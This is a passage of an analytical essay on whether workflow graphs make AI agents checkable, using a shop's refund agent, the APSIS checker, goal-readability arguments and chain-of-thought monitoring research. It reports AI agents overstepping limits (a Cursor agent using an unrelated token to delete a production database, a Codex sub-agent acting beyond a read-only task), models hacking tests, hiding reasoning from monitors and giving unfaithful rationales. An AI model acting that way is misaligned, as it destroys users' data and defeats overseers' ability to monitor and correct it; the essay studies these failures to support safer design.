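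This check would flag the refund graph because small refunds reach the payment node without approval. The shop intended that, but the check doesn't account for the $100 limit on refunds that skip approval. The shop could use separate payment nodes for small and large refunds and require approval only before the large-refund node. The graph would then pass, but it would also pass if somebody changed the limit in the If node to $1,000.

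We can also draw the agent loop as a graph, with the model in the middle and edges to and from each tool. The same check shows that the model can go straight to the refund tool. Almost any rule about the order of steps fails, because the graph allows every order. A rule passes only if it holds for all sixty million sequences. For example, an agent with no tool for deleting files passes the rule that it never calls one.

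### Sound workflows

Researchers who study business processes were checking workflows by machine long before language models. In 1998, Wil van der Aalst described how to model a workflow as a Petri net with one start and one end, called a *workflow net*. A token at the start represents one case, such as a refund request, and the steps move, split and merge tokens until the case reaches the end. A workflow net is *sound* if it meets three conditions:

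- Every run can finish. Whatever has happened so far, some route still leads to the end.
- Every run finishes cleanly. When a token reaches the end, there are no tokens left elsewhere.
- No step is dead. For each step, there is at least one possible run that uses it.

The refund graph would break the first condition if its designer forgot to connect the "refuse" branch, because a refused request would then stay in the workflow forever. It would break the second if it sent the customer a reply and ended while staff were still deciding, because a late approval might then trigger a payment after the customer had been refused. It would break the third if it had a gift card payment step that no edge led to.

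A program can always determine whether an ordinary workflow net is sound. But soundness concerns only whether cases get through the process properly, so a workflow that refunds every customer twice can still be sound.

### Rice's theorem

In the early 1950s, Henry Gordon Rice proved that if a question about a program's behaviour has the answer yes for some programs and no for others, no checker can answer it correctly for every program. One such question is "Does this program ever issue a refund?"

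To see why, suppose a checker could always determine whether a program will issue a refund. Take any program P that can't issue refunds, and write a new program that runs P and then issues a refund. The new program issues a refund only if P finishes, so we could also use the checker to find out whether P finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine this for every P.

Like graphs, code can be checked by machine. Rice's theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program, but a checker can still be right about a particular one, and the coded refund graph is a very simple program. A checker can also return "unknown", or flag everything it can't verify, including some programs that are fine. Type checkers do roughly the latter, rejecting some programs that would have run without trouble.

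The same limit applies to low-code tools. An n8n Code node can contain any script, so its behavior is as hard to determine as that of any other program. Graph checkers avoid this problem by checking the connections between steps and relying on a short description of each step. They can also do this for Python if the library exposes the graph.

### How APSIS checks a workflow

*Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* presents APSIS, a more ambitious checker than Agentproof. The researchers knew of no earlier tool that checked a workflow's logic before it ran, though Agentproof had come out in March 2026. APSIS works in three stages:

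1. A separate front end for each framework reads the workflow that a developer's code has built, or the JSON file from a visual editor. Without running the workflow, it translates it into a graph format that is the same for every framework.
2. APSIS compares this graph with twelve bug patterns.
3. For each match, it reports the step, connection or shared field responsible.

In the common format, a workflow is W = (V, E, Σ, κ, λ), where:

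- V is the set of steps, such as the order lookup and the payment.
- E is the set of connections. Each has a type, so that APSIS can distinguish an edge that carries data from one that passes control or attaches a tool to a model.
- Σ is the set of *channels*, which are named fields that several steps can read or change. Each channel has a rule, called a *reducer*, for combining values that arrive at the same time.
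- κ gives each step a kind, such as agent, tool, router or human.
- λ adds *behavioural labels* to steps and connections. For example, a label may record that a step can't start without a certain input.

APSIS also records how the framework schedules steps, because the same graph can behave differently under different scheduling rules. If APSIS can't determine before the run where an edge leads, it treats the edge as unsafe.

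### Two steps that call each other forever

The main example is a LangGraph program with three steps. *Research* passes control to *analyze*, *analyze* passes it to *verify*, and *verify* always passes it back to *analyze*. LangGraph accepts the program, and each step looks reasonable by itself.

To find the fault, APSIS first looks for groups in which every step can reach every other. *Analyze* and *verify* form such a group, but *research* isn't part of it because no edge leads back to it. A group matches the pattern for a runaway loop if it has no suitable exit and contains either more than one step or a step that leads to itself. No edge leads out of the group formed by *analyze* and *verify*, so APSIS reports them. A run that reaches them will keep calling both until something outside the graph stops it, such as a limit on the number of rounds.

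One repair is to let *verify* end the run when the analysis passes its check. Adding a maximum number of rounds makes this safer, because if a model does the check, the analysis might never pass. One of the bugs APSIS found in real projects was a loop that ended only when a model set a flag.

### The source of the $47,000 bill

The researchers present this program as the source code behind a real incident, in which a single run cost $47,000 instead of less than $50. They cite Anhaia's *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself*, a post on the programming site DEV Community that retells a story first published on Medium and picked up by Tech Startups in November 2025. ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) summarises the account of GetOnStack, whose team ran the agents. Two of the four agents in a market research system kept asking each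 other for help and clarification, and nobody noticed for 11 days.

The evidence for the amount is thin. GetOnStack was developing a product to prevent such failures, and ZenML warns that GetOnStack's account is also a product pitch. Both retellings give weekly costs of $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400, which add up to $25,658, and neither accounts for the other $21,000 or so. The $50 is Anhaia's example of a spending cap, not a figure from the incident. Goryachev's *When Two AI Agents Talk to Each Other for Eleven Days* still called the story "a real documented incident" in August 2026, but the retellings add no independent evidence.

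The program also doesn't match the accounts very well. Its fixed edge always sends *verify* back to *analyze*, whereas in Anhaia's description the agents could message each other, and each model's output triggered further requests to the other. This sounds more like two agent loops than a workflow. If their tools were declared in advance, a checker could have warned that the two agents could call each other without limit, but it couldn't have predicted that they would. A cap on calls or spending would have stopped them without analyzing the graph.

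### Bugs that the shape of the graph doesn't show

The bug reports behind APSIS are better evidence than this story. There are 861 of them, collected from the public issue trackers of 13 frameworks, including code libraries and visual builders, and 783 were classed as workflow bugs. About a quarter were *structural*, meaning the fault is visible in the shape of the graph. The other three quarters were *behavioural*, meaning the graph looks fine but the fault depends on how a step or channel behaves.

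One of NVIDIA's published example workflows splits a batch of work among parallel steps, and each step writes a summary to the same channel. The graph correctly shows this, but the channel had no rule for combining the summaries. If two steps finished together, one summary could overwrite the other or the run could crash, and a test with a small batch might never reveal the bug. NVIDIA's maintainers added the missing rule after APSIS flagged the problem.

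The researchers sort workflow bugs into six categories, shown here with examples from the refund agent:

| Category | What is wrong | How it could affect a refund |
|---|---|---|
| Stalled and runaway workflows | A step never gets what it needs to start, or a loop has no exit | The reply step waits for a staff decision even when nobody needed to ask staff |
| Broken data handoffs | One step's output doesn't fit the next step's input | The model step returns "about ninety dollars" where the If node needs a number |
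| Misrouted dispatch | A route leads to a missing step or a dead end, or joins a branch that should stay separate | A misspelt name sends large refunds to an approval step that doesn't exist |
| Corrupted shared state | Steps overwrite each other's data, or read it too early | Two parallel order lookups write to the same field, and one order disappears |
| Unwired subflows | A workflow inside another workflow doesn't get a required input | The main workflow starts the payment workflow without an order number |
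| Role and interrupt violations | A step has tools that its role shouldn't include, or a request for human approval comes at the wrong time | Staff get an approval request before any model has read the email |

The three-quarters figure doesn't cover everything that goes wrong with agents, because the researchers kept only bugs that leave a visible difference between the broken workflow's definition and the repaired one. They excluded reports about configuration, the computing environment and model quality. *When Agents Fail* (Islam, Ayon and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,268 agent bugs, and its categories include incorrect prompts, model output in a format the program can't read, and requests that the chosen model can't carry out. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) also collected failures that involved outside services, user inputs and infrastructure.

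### How many bugs the checkers found

The researchers tested APSIS on 135 buggy workflows from six frameworks and on the repaired version of each. It flagged about 113 of the buggy workflows (84%, its *recall*) and about 11 of the repaired ones, so 91% of its alarms were correct (its *precision*). A typical check took 0.7 seconds.

| Checker | Buggy workflows flagged | Repaired workflows flagged |
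|---|---|---|
| The frameworks' own checks | 0% | 0% |
| CodeQL, a general tool for finding bugs in code | 7% | 3% |
| CodeQL with added rules for reading the graph | 17% | 6% |
| Language models (GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek-V4) | 77–88% | 49–67% |
| APSIS | 84% | 8% |

The zero for the frameworks' own checks probably understates how many mistakes they catch, because a developer usually fixes a caught mistake at once and has no reason to report a bug.

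The language models found about as many bugs as APSIS, but they also flagged roughly half or more of the repaired workflows as buggy. When they also had to name the right category of bug, their recall fell to between 39% and 44%. The researchers had removed comments and other free text from the workflows, so the models had less information than they would in an ordinary code review. Even so, reviewers will soon ignore the alarms if half of the correct workflows trigger one.

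Half the workflows in this test contained a bug, so the precision was higher than it would be in a company where most workflows are fine. If 100 of a company's 1,000 workflows had such a bug, the same rates would give 84 correct alarms and 72 false alarms. The bug patterns and the test cases also came from the same collection of reports, so APSIS may do worse on unfamiliar kinds of bugs.

The researchers also tried APSIS on more than 40 open-source agent projects. It found 36 previously unknown bugs. The projects' maintainers fixed 33 and confirmed the other three. At least half involved corrupted shared state. One bug was in LangChain's own function for creating agents, which could crash the program by sending a run to a step that wasn't on the list of permitted destinations. These results are convincing evidence that APSIS finds real bugs, but the study doesn't report how many false alarms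 it raised in these projects, so we can't tell how much work it took to find the 36.

The main threats the researchers see to their results are changes in the frameworks themselves. A new release may run the same graph differently, which means updating the front end for that framework, and each new framework needs its own front end. n8n isn't among the six frameworks APSIS supports, so companies that use it would have to wait for a front end or build one.

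### The same checks for drawn and coded graphs

Two of the six frameworks, Flowise and Langflow, are visual builders. APSIS found 83% of the bugs in Flowise workflows and 92% in Langflow workflows, compared with 76% to 88% for the four code libraries. It raised false alarms on 17% of repaired Flowise workflows and 15% of repaired Langflow workflows, compared with 3% to 8% for the libraries. APSIS therefore did not perform clearly better overall on the visual builders, and the differences may be due to chance because each framework had only 13 to 33 buggy workflows.

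Stating a workflow's structure explicitly helps a machine check it. The researchers credit the high recall for Langflow to its exported files, which specify the type of data each connection carries and what a step needs before it can start. A code library can require developers to state the same things, so a machine check doesn't need a canvas, though a finance manager may find one easier to read.

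Drawing a workflow also didn't prevent bugs in the behaviour of its steps. Behavioural bugs made up 75% of the workflow bugs reported for Flowise and 64% of those for Langflow, compared with 79% for LangGraph and 51% for Haystack, another code library. So in both visual builders, looking only at the shape of the graph would not have revealed most of the reported workflow bugs.

A second test gives a somewhat higher figure for what the structure reveals. With its behavioural patterns switched off, APSIS still flagged half the buggy workflows. But the remaining patterns also used data types, which a canvas may not show, and any alarm on a buggy workflow counted, even if it came from a pattern for a different category. For runaway and stalled workflows, recall fell from 81% to 24%. A diagram shows a loop, but not whether an input is mandatory or has a default value, which can determine whether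 a step ever starts.

### What remains unchecked

None of these checks can establish that a model step's output is true, and Xavier and colleagues state that Agentproof does not try to. A refund workflow with sound logic can still refund the wrong order if a model misreads the order number. A checker would also miss the shop's currency mistake unless somebody had recorded the currency in the workflow.

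A checker's results also depend on how accurately each step is described. Agentproof classifies LangGraph nodes partly by name, so a node called "human review" might count as an approval step even if its code approves everything automatically. The description may also leave out something the code does, such as sending an email while it looks up an order. Some programming languages reduce this risk by requiring each function to declare its side effects.

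If a framework lets the graph change during a run, for example by adding another agent, the earlier check doesn't cover the new graph. The program then has to either check the new graph before continuing or prevent such changes.

A workflow that is complete enough to run can still fail often. *Demystifying the Lifecycle of Failures in Platform-Orchestrated Agentic Workflows* (2025) tested ten workflows on Dify and Coze, two platforms with visual editors, and recorded 293 failures on 1,387 test items, or about one in five.

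Finding such failures requires running the agent. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) points out that many failures are visible only in the execution trace, and that a correct result can be hard to define. The refund agent could write many acceptable apologies for the same late parcel, so a test can't just compare its reply with one expected text.

The shop could test the agent against rules that should hold in every run. For instance, the refund should never exceed the order total, and the amount in the reply should match the amount paid. The shop could run these tests on old emails before launch, and have the payment service enforce the order-total rule on every new refund.

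## What a workflow reveals about an agent's goals

The shop can test that its agent never refunds more than the order total, but passing that test doesn't show what the agent is for. The fourth premise of Berthold's argument is that a reader can tell from the workflow what goal the designer intended. Other writers go further and argue that explicit structure can show the agent's own goal. "Goal" can mean at least four things, and a workflow shows some of them much better than others.

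### Four meanings of "goal"

- The *intended goal* is what the designer wants the agent to achieve. The shop wants customers with a good reason to get their money back, and nobody else.
- The *written goal* is what the prompts, branches and settings express, such as the $100 limit and the prompt's definition of a reason for a refund.
- The *served goal* is the end that the whole system's behaviour promotes, whether or not anybody wanted it or wrote it down.
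- The *learned objective* is whatever the model itself pursues as a result of its training, if it pursues anything.

An agent can learn a different goal from the one its designer intended, even when the designer is careful. *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2023) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a program to find cheese in a maze by rewarding it for reaching the cheese. The cheese was usually in the upper right corner during training, and the program learned to go to that corner instead of to the cheese.

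A written goal can also leave out something the designer would have wanted. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagine an AI system that controls a deep-sea submarine and has orders to extract minerals. It meets an unknown form of intelligent life that the mining harms. They admit that the system might keep mining, though they think a human might do the same.

Claims about served goals need some caution, because people can find a purpose in almost any behaviour. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, as saying that one could fit a utility function (a formula for scoring outcomes) to any set of actions. A more useful test is whether the supposed goal helps predict behaviour. owencb's *Decomposing Agency* (2024) summarises the philosopher Daniel Dennett's version of this idea, that we treat something as an agent if assuming it has beliefs and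 desires makes it easier to predict. If somebody claims that the refund agent favours closing cases quickly, the claim should help predict what the agent will do with next week's emails.

### What the refund graph displays

| Goal | Does the low-code graph show it? | Where else to look |
|---|---|---|
| Intended goal | Only as far as the designer wrote it down | The shop's refund policy, or the designer |
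| Written goal | Yes, if the reader opens the nodes | The exported JSON file |
| Served goal | No | The results of many cases |
| Learned objective | No | Varied tests of the model, which give some evidence but no certainty |

Suppose the model in the first step favours closing cases quickly, perhaps because its developer rewarded it in training for finishing tasks. The shop's prompt tells it to return "unclear" when an email mentions two orders, so that a person can take over. The model usually picks one of the orders instead, and the case closes within seconds. The finance manager can see from the graph that refunds above $100 need approval, but not that the model prefers to close cases, because nobody wrote that preference into a node, branch or prompt.

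She could find signs of it by checking old cases. If 40 of 500 emails mentioned two orders and the model returned "unclear" for only 12 of them, the agent is closing cases that should have gone to a person. This count is some evidence about the served goal, but it doesn't establish the learned objective, because a model that tends to overlook the second order number could produce the same count.

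The other three builds differ mainly in how easy the written goal is to read. It may be clearest in the agent loop, where one prompt explains the whole job, while the graphs spread it over several branches and two prompts.

### Beliefs and plans stored as sentences

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that a certain kind of agent has goals that people can simply read. Their *language agents* combine a language model with files of sentences that function as the agent's beliefs, desires, plans and observations. The main example is Smallville, a simulated town that other researchers filled with such agents. Each agent starts with a written backstory that includes its goals. From then on, it works roughly like this:

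1. The program records what the agent observes, as sentences in a long memory file.
2. The model scores the memories for importance and selects the ones that matter in the current situation.
3. The model also draws general conclusions from the memories and adds them to the file.
4. Each day, the model writes a plan based on the selected sentences. The agent follows the plan, which the model can revise if something happens.

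One resident, Sam Moore, began a day with the goal of running in a local election and spent the day asking people to vote for him. His file contained both the goal and the plan, written in English.

The argument for reading goals this way has three premises:

1. A language agent stores its goals, beliefs and plans as sentences.
2. The program around the model makes those sentences determine what the agent does.
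3. People can read and understand the sentences, and so can less capable AI systems that check them automatically.

It follows that people can find out what a language agent is pursuing, and stop it if they have to. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini need to assume only that the agent behaves as though it has beliefs and desires, not that it really has them. They also accept that nobody can read the model inside it, but we explain what people do by their reasons without being able to read their neurons.

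Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also see a benefit in being able to give language agents goals in English. Researchers once rewarded a program for the height of a red Lego brick's underside, hoping it would learn to stack the red brick on a blue one. It learned to flip the red brick over instead. With a language agent, a user can simply ask for the red brick to go on top. To illustrate the combined effect of such benefits, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini start from another researcher's estimate of about 10% for the risk that humanity loses control of highly capable AI and suffers a permanent catastrophe. They reduce it to 1.9% on modest assumptions, or 0.05% on bolder ones. They chose the size of the reductions by judgement, so the figures mostly reflect their confidence in the argument.

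This argument doesn't require a diagram or even a fixed order of steps. A language agent is an agent loop with a written memory, and its goals would be just as readable in a plain text file.

### Separate components for planning, judging and acting

Drexler, in *The Open Agency Model* (2023), proposes something closer to a workflow. He contrasts a single opaque agent, which plans and acts by itself, with an "open agency", which gives those jobs to different components. His argument also comes down to a few premises:

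1. People supply the goal as a prompt, with limits such as a budget and a schedule, and models propose several plans.
2. Other components, independent of the planners, compare and criticise the plans to help with the choice.
3. Agents built for particular tasks carry out the chosen plan in small steps, while others monitor the results.
4. Each plan has to pass between components in a form that the next component can interpret, so people can usually read it too.

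If these conditions hold, people can see the agent's goals and plans and have several chances to reject a bad plan before much has happened. In the shop's case, one model might propose refunding $140 for a damaged lamp and give its reasons, a second might compare the proposal with the refund policy, and a payment node would issue the refund only after the proposal had passed that check and a member of staff had approved it.

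Drexler qualifies the last premise in a footnote, saying that the next component must be able to interpret a plan, but people can do so only "with caveats". He suggests rejecting plans that come with poor explanations. He also stresses that he is separating roles, not systems, so one very capable model could fill every role. If the shop used one model to both propose and judge refunds, a preference for closing cases quickly might influence both steps.

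### Stated reasons and operative reasons

Both arguments work only if the written reasons are the ones that produce the action. In Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument, this is the premise that the stored sentences determine what the agent does. But a model has to turn those sentences into an action, and something else may influence which action it produces.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss a 2023 experiment in which Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 prompts containing a hint, such as the user's own guess at the answer. The models sometimes reasoned their way to the suggested answer without mentioning the hint. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that nobody would put biased prompts into a language agent, and that GPT-4 didn't make the mistake when they tried similar prompts on it.

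The first reply doesn't work for an agent that reads email. Customers write part of the refund agent's input, and "I think you owe me a refund" is the kind of hint that Turpin and colleagues used. A commenter on the Alignment Forum version of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's paper raised a related problem. The AI researcher Paul Christiano had worried about attacks on the underlying model in a somewhat similar design and proposed burdensome solutions, but the commenter found no similar discussion of language agents.

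Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also consider a model that has its own goals and slips them into its plans. They think this would be difficult, because the model doesn't know that its outputs control an agent, and because it would have to store any long-term scheme in a memory that people can read. The first reason is now weak, since today's agent prompts usually tell the model that it is an agent and which tools it has. The second is still a good reason to doubt elaborate schemes. But a preference for closing cases quickly needs no scheme or memory, because it can influence each answer separately.

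Asking the model about its preferences may not help either. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) trained models of several sizes on the preferences of 100 characters, then compared the models' choices with their reported preferences. Partway through training, the largest model scored 0.82 for choosing in line with the preferences but only about 0.25 for describing them correctly. Later, the scores were 0.92 and 0.83, though nobody had trained the model to describe its preferences. So a model can act on a preference before it can report it, and two versions of the same model can make similar choices but differ greatly in how well they describe the preferences behind them.

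A better reply to the objection is that explanations can be useful without being complete. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) counts an explanation as faithful if it helps an observer predict what the model will do with a similar input, and it finds that models' explanations of their own answers do help. If the model's explanation for approving a refund is that the parcel was late, the shop could change the delivery date in the email and check whether the answer changes.

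### What current models' reasoning reveals

Many recent models write out a *chain of thought*, a stretch of reasoning in text, before they act or answer. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a paper by researchers from several AI companies, research institutes and universities, recommend monitoring it for signs of intended misbehaviour. They give two reasons why this can work:

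- On hard tasks, a model may *need* to write its reasoning down. In the usual design of language models, called the Transformer, information passes through a fixed number of layers for each piece of text. The results of the later layers can get back to the earlier ones only through the text that the model writes, so a long enough series of steps has to pass through that text.
- On easier tasks, a model may still *tend* to write its reasoning down, although it could manage without.

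Reading a model's reasoning has helped in practice. For instance, models that exploited flaws in a test have written "Let's hack" in their reasoning. But Korbak and colleagues call this way of monitoring models fragile. Rewarding a model for reasoning that looks good may teach it to write acceptable reasoning instead of the reasoning it uses, and new designs might let models do much of their thinking without text.

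The argument from hard tasks isn't much use for the refund agent, because finding an order number in an email is easy. Dividing a job into small steps makes each step easier, so a model may be able to do its part of a workflow without writing any reasoning. Advocates of workflows seldom mention this disadvantage, which works against the gain in faithfulness that Radhakrishnan and colleagues found when models answered sub-questions in separate contexts.

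Researchers have no single accepted measure of how much a chain of thought reveals. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores a chain of thought's legibility and coverage, meaning how much of the necessary reasoning it contains. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews earlier tests, including one in which models trained to reason were substantially more faithful than models without that training. That test used only one kind of hint and one set of exam questions. Other work it reviews found that a model can appear faithful but still be hard to monitor because it leaves out important factors.

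The newest evidence mostly suggests that models' reasoning is becoming less readable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September, the day GPT-6 Astra was released, reports that Astra is less monitorable than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. OpenAI added that these findings came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions overall.

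OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports tests without such instructions. After Astra carried out a task, a second model, called the monitor, answered a question about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced Astra's answer. The monitor saw either only Astra's chain of thought, only its actions and final answers, or everything.

Monitors that saw only the chain of thought did worse with Astra than with Sol for most lengths of reasoning. OpenAI attributes most of the difference to Astra's shorter chains of thought, some of them empty or nearly empty. The gap narrowed when Astra wrote more, but it remained in a few tests. On one set of health questions, a cue the testers had added changed Astra's answers, but the chain of thought contained a rationale that looked independent of the cue. Turpin and colleagues found the same pattern in 2023, so Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini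 were too quick to hope that newer models no longer showed it.

Monitors that saw only actions and final answers did better with Astra than with Sol, partly because Astra's final answers more often mentioned what had influenced them. OpenAI doesn't think all of this improvement is meaningful. Across these tests, monitors that could read the reasoning still did substantially better than monitors that could see only the actions, so the chain of thought is still useful evidence, though weaker than it was.

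Other developers report mixed results. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, reviewed what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026. Google DeepMind considered its new Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than earlier models, though it found the model's reasoning legible and informative. Anthropic's audits consistently found some unfaithful reasoning, but less in more powerful models. The companies use different tests, so nobody can rank their models by these results. Davies and Bearman recommend letting qualified outsiders read the raw chains of thought and check the companies' figures.

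The design of the models may matter more in the long run. According to press reports that OpenAI hasn't fully confirmed, Astra uses a "looped" Transformer, which can do more of its reasoning before it writes anything. Several experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra than that other companies might follow its example and take the technique further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning.

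### Ends that no component states

Even if every stated reason were the real one, a reader could understand each component's goal and still miss the whole system's goal. This is an objection to Drexler's conclusion that readable components make a readable agency. One commenter on his post replied that a system of perfectly well-behaved parts could still drift in a direction nobody wants, and gave the example of badly behaved companies full of good people.

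Gwern gives the example of a navigation app such as Waze, which finds a good route for each driver. When many drivers follow its advice at once, traffic in an area can get worse for everybody. Nobody programmed the app to create traffic jams, and someone who carefully read the code for choosing one driver's route might not realize that the app creates them.

The same could happen with the shop's refunds. Suppose the workflow sorts the cases waiting for approval so that staff see the quickest ones first, because this clears the most cases per hour. A complicated claim for $900 goes to the back, and simple claims keep arriving ahead of it. The sorting node and the staff both do what they are supposed to, but the customers with the most money at stake wait the longest, and this result isn't written in any prompt or branch.

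Drexler would presumably reply that an open agency also monitors results and revises its plans. This works if somebody measures the right thing, in this case the waiting time for large claims. A monitor that checks each component separately would find no fault. But the objection gives no reason to prefer a single opaque agent, which can also have unwanted effects and offers fewer places to look for their cause.

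### Competition and agents that choose their own actions

Readable systems are of little use if nobody builds them. Karnofsky distinguishes a *tool*, which works out the best action and shows it to a person, from an *agent*, which works out the best action and takes it. He expected that advanced AI could remain a tool, but Gwern argues that agents will outcompete tools.

One economic reason is that when some steps get faster, the slowest step increasingly determines how long the whole process takes. Suppose a large refund takes an hour, including 54 minutes of waiting for staff to approve it. Even if the shop made every other step instant, the refund would still take 54 minutes. To go much faster, the shop has to speed up the approval or remove it, so there will always be some pressure to raise the $100 limit.

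Gwern's other reason is that choosing actions makes a system more intelligent. A system that decides what to look up, and how long to work on each part of a problem, can use its effort better than one that must process whatever it receives. The refund agent loop, for example, can ask a customer which order she means, while the low-code graph can do so only if its designer included that step. An agent can also imitate a tool by only answering, so it should never have to do worse than one, provided it has learned when not to act.

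*Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that today's companies build agents because their users want them. n8n released standalone agents alongside its workflows in September, which fits this account.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expect competition to favour readable systems. They argue that language agents are more capable and easier to use than rival designs, and that governments, companies and consumers prefer systems they can understand. Gwern's objection is also less of a problem for them than for Drexler or the shop, because language agents already choose their own actions.

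Drexler answers that large organisations separate planning, decisions and auditing for good reasons, and that the losses from merging them would outweigh the gains. A reader defending him suggested that open agencies would suit any use in which the user has to answer for harm, even if running several models to check one another took 10 to 20 times as much computing. Refunds may well be such a use, since the shop loses money when its agent makes a mistake. Gwern's argument is about what people will build, so if he is right, readable workflows may become less common, but they won't become harder to read.

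### Narrowing what a model can act on

The fixed steps in the low-code refund graph limit what the model can do, even if nobody can find out what goal it is pursuing. The first model step can return only an order number and a reason from a fixed list, so it can't raise the $100 limit or skip the approval for a larger refund. At 200 emails a day, with at most one refund per email, the agent can pay out no more than $20,000 a day without approval, which the finance manager can work out without knowing anything about the model.

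The same limits can make the model's objective harder to discover, because a step that returns only an order number and a reason gives little evidence of why the model chose them. If the shop used the same model in the agent loop, the traces might show within a week that it never asks customers a question, which could reveal a preference for closing cases quickly. In the low-code graph, that preference would show up only as an occasional wrong order number, which looks like an ordinary mistake.

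## What a workflow reveals and limits in an agent's side effects

The $20,000 maximum on a day's automatic refunds depends on money leaving only through the payment node. This is an instance of the fifth premise of Berthold's argument, that the agent causes side effects only through visible steps. The premise is harder to test than it looks, partly because programmers and AI safety researchers mean different things by "side effect".

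### Two meanings of "side effect"

For a programmer, every change a step makes outside its own result is a side effect, including a correct refund.

In AI safety, a side effect is harm that a system causes while pursuing something else. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) treats side effects as accidents that result from giving a system the wrong objective. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) uses the example of a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase. The designer could add a penalty for breaking vases, but a complicated environment has too many things the robot could damage for anyone to list. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) attributes the problem to the system's model of its surroundings, which is always incomplete.

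A software agent can cause unintended harm only through a side effect in the programmer's sense, because some step has to send, write, pay or delete something. Limiting those steps prevents some harms that nobody thought of. If the refund agent has no means of deleting an order, it can't delete one because of a strange goal or a misunderstanding. But limiting steps doesn't prevent harm from permitted actions. The email node will send a reply that promises a customer free shipping for life just as it sends any other reply.

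### The graph as a list of possible effects

The low-code refund graph has three nodes meant to change something outside the workflow. One messages staff, one pays customers and one emails them. The other nodes mostly read or compute, though the trigger may mark an email as read, and the model steps send the customer's text to the company that runs the model. A reviewer could list these effects in a minute. She could get nearly the same list from the agent loop's four tools, but the graph also shows the order of the steps and the conditions under which they run.

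The list is complete only if each node can do no more than it appears to. Three common features of low-code tools make this hard to judge:

- A general HTTP node can send a request to any web address. The same box might fetch an exchange rate or cancel an order, depending on its settings. If a model step supplies part of the address, even the settings don't determine what the node will do.
- A script node can do whatever the platform allows its script to do, and the box looks the same in every case.
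- A credential may permit much more than the node needs.

Tang and colleagues ran into all three when they classified the nodes in public n8n workflows. They counted Code nodes as logic, whatever the script did. They noted that a general HTTP node might contain a call to a language model that their program didn't recognise. The workflow files leave out private credentials, so nobody can tell from them what the credentials permit.

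Checking only where changes are expected can miss an agent's side effects. *ETAS* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a user's report about Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in which a sub-agent with a read-only review task called an image generator and saved an unrelated picture outside the project folder. The project's files were unchanged, so inspecting that folder would have revealed nothing wrong.

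### The token that could delete a database

In 2026, PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses, lost its live database in nine seconds. Financial Express's *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* reports the account of PocketOS founder Jer Crane. An agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task when it encountered a credential mismatch. It found an access token in a file unrelated to the task and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider.

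PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. According to Crane, nothing warned him that the token also gave full authority over Railway's programming interface, including the power to delete volumes. Railway didn't ask for confirmation before the agent deleted the volume, and it kept the backups on the same volume, so the agent deleted those too. PocketOS later got its data back. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* says the data came from an internal snapshot, and blames the deletion on excessive permissions and the lack of human confirmation.

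When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed and quoted an instruction never to run destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, but the instruction didn't prevent the deletion. A $100 limit that exists only in a prompt could fail in the same way.

A fixed workflow would probably have prevented this deletion even with the same token, because its node would have made only the configured domain request. However, the token would still have been dangerous if anything else could read it, such as a script node. A token that worked only for domains couldn't have deleted the volume in any design.

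### How much the refund agent can pay in a day

The $20,000 maximum is the number of runs in a day times the number of refunds per run times the largest refund that doesn't need approval.

200 runs × 1 refund × $100 = $20,000

The maximum holds even if the model follows an attacker's instructions, but only if something enforces each number. The shop receives about 200 emails a day, but somebody could send it 2,000 and raise the maximum to $200,000, so the shop has to stop the workflow after 200 runs a day. The limit of one refund per run depends on the payment node's settings. If n8n makes up to three attempts at a payment, and the payment service pays each time but its confirmation gets lost, the customer receives $300. Payment services can prevent this by ignoring repeated requests with the same identifier. If the shop still has its currency mistake, a £100 refund costs $130 and the maximum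 is $26,000.

With 200 runs enforced, the designs compare as follows:

| Design | Most per run without approval | Most per day |
|---|---|---|
| Either graph, with one payment attempt | $100 | $20,000 |
| Either graph, with three attempts that all pay | $300 | $60,000 |
| Agent loop, with the limit only in its prompt | Whatever the payment account allows | Whatever the payment account allows |
| Agent loop, with a $100 limit inside the refund tool and up to ten calls | $1,000 | $200,000 |
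| Agent loop, with the same tool and one refund per run | $100 | $20,000 |

The agent loop in the last row has the same maximum as the graph, although nobody can predict the order of its actions. A program enforces this limit by blocking the second refund, and it would work just as well without a diagram. The diagram makes the limit easier to find, but a reader of Python could find it in a ten-line refund function.

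For the script-writing agent, the limit has to be outside the shop's refund function, because a script that can read the payment credentials can bypass that function and contact the payment service directly. The shop could put the limit in the payment service itself, or in a small program that alone holds the credentials. A daily limit on total refunds there, say $3,000, would work for all four builds, regardless of the number of runs.

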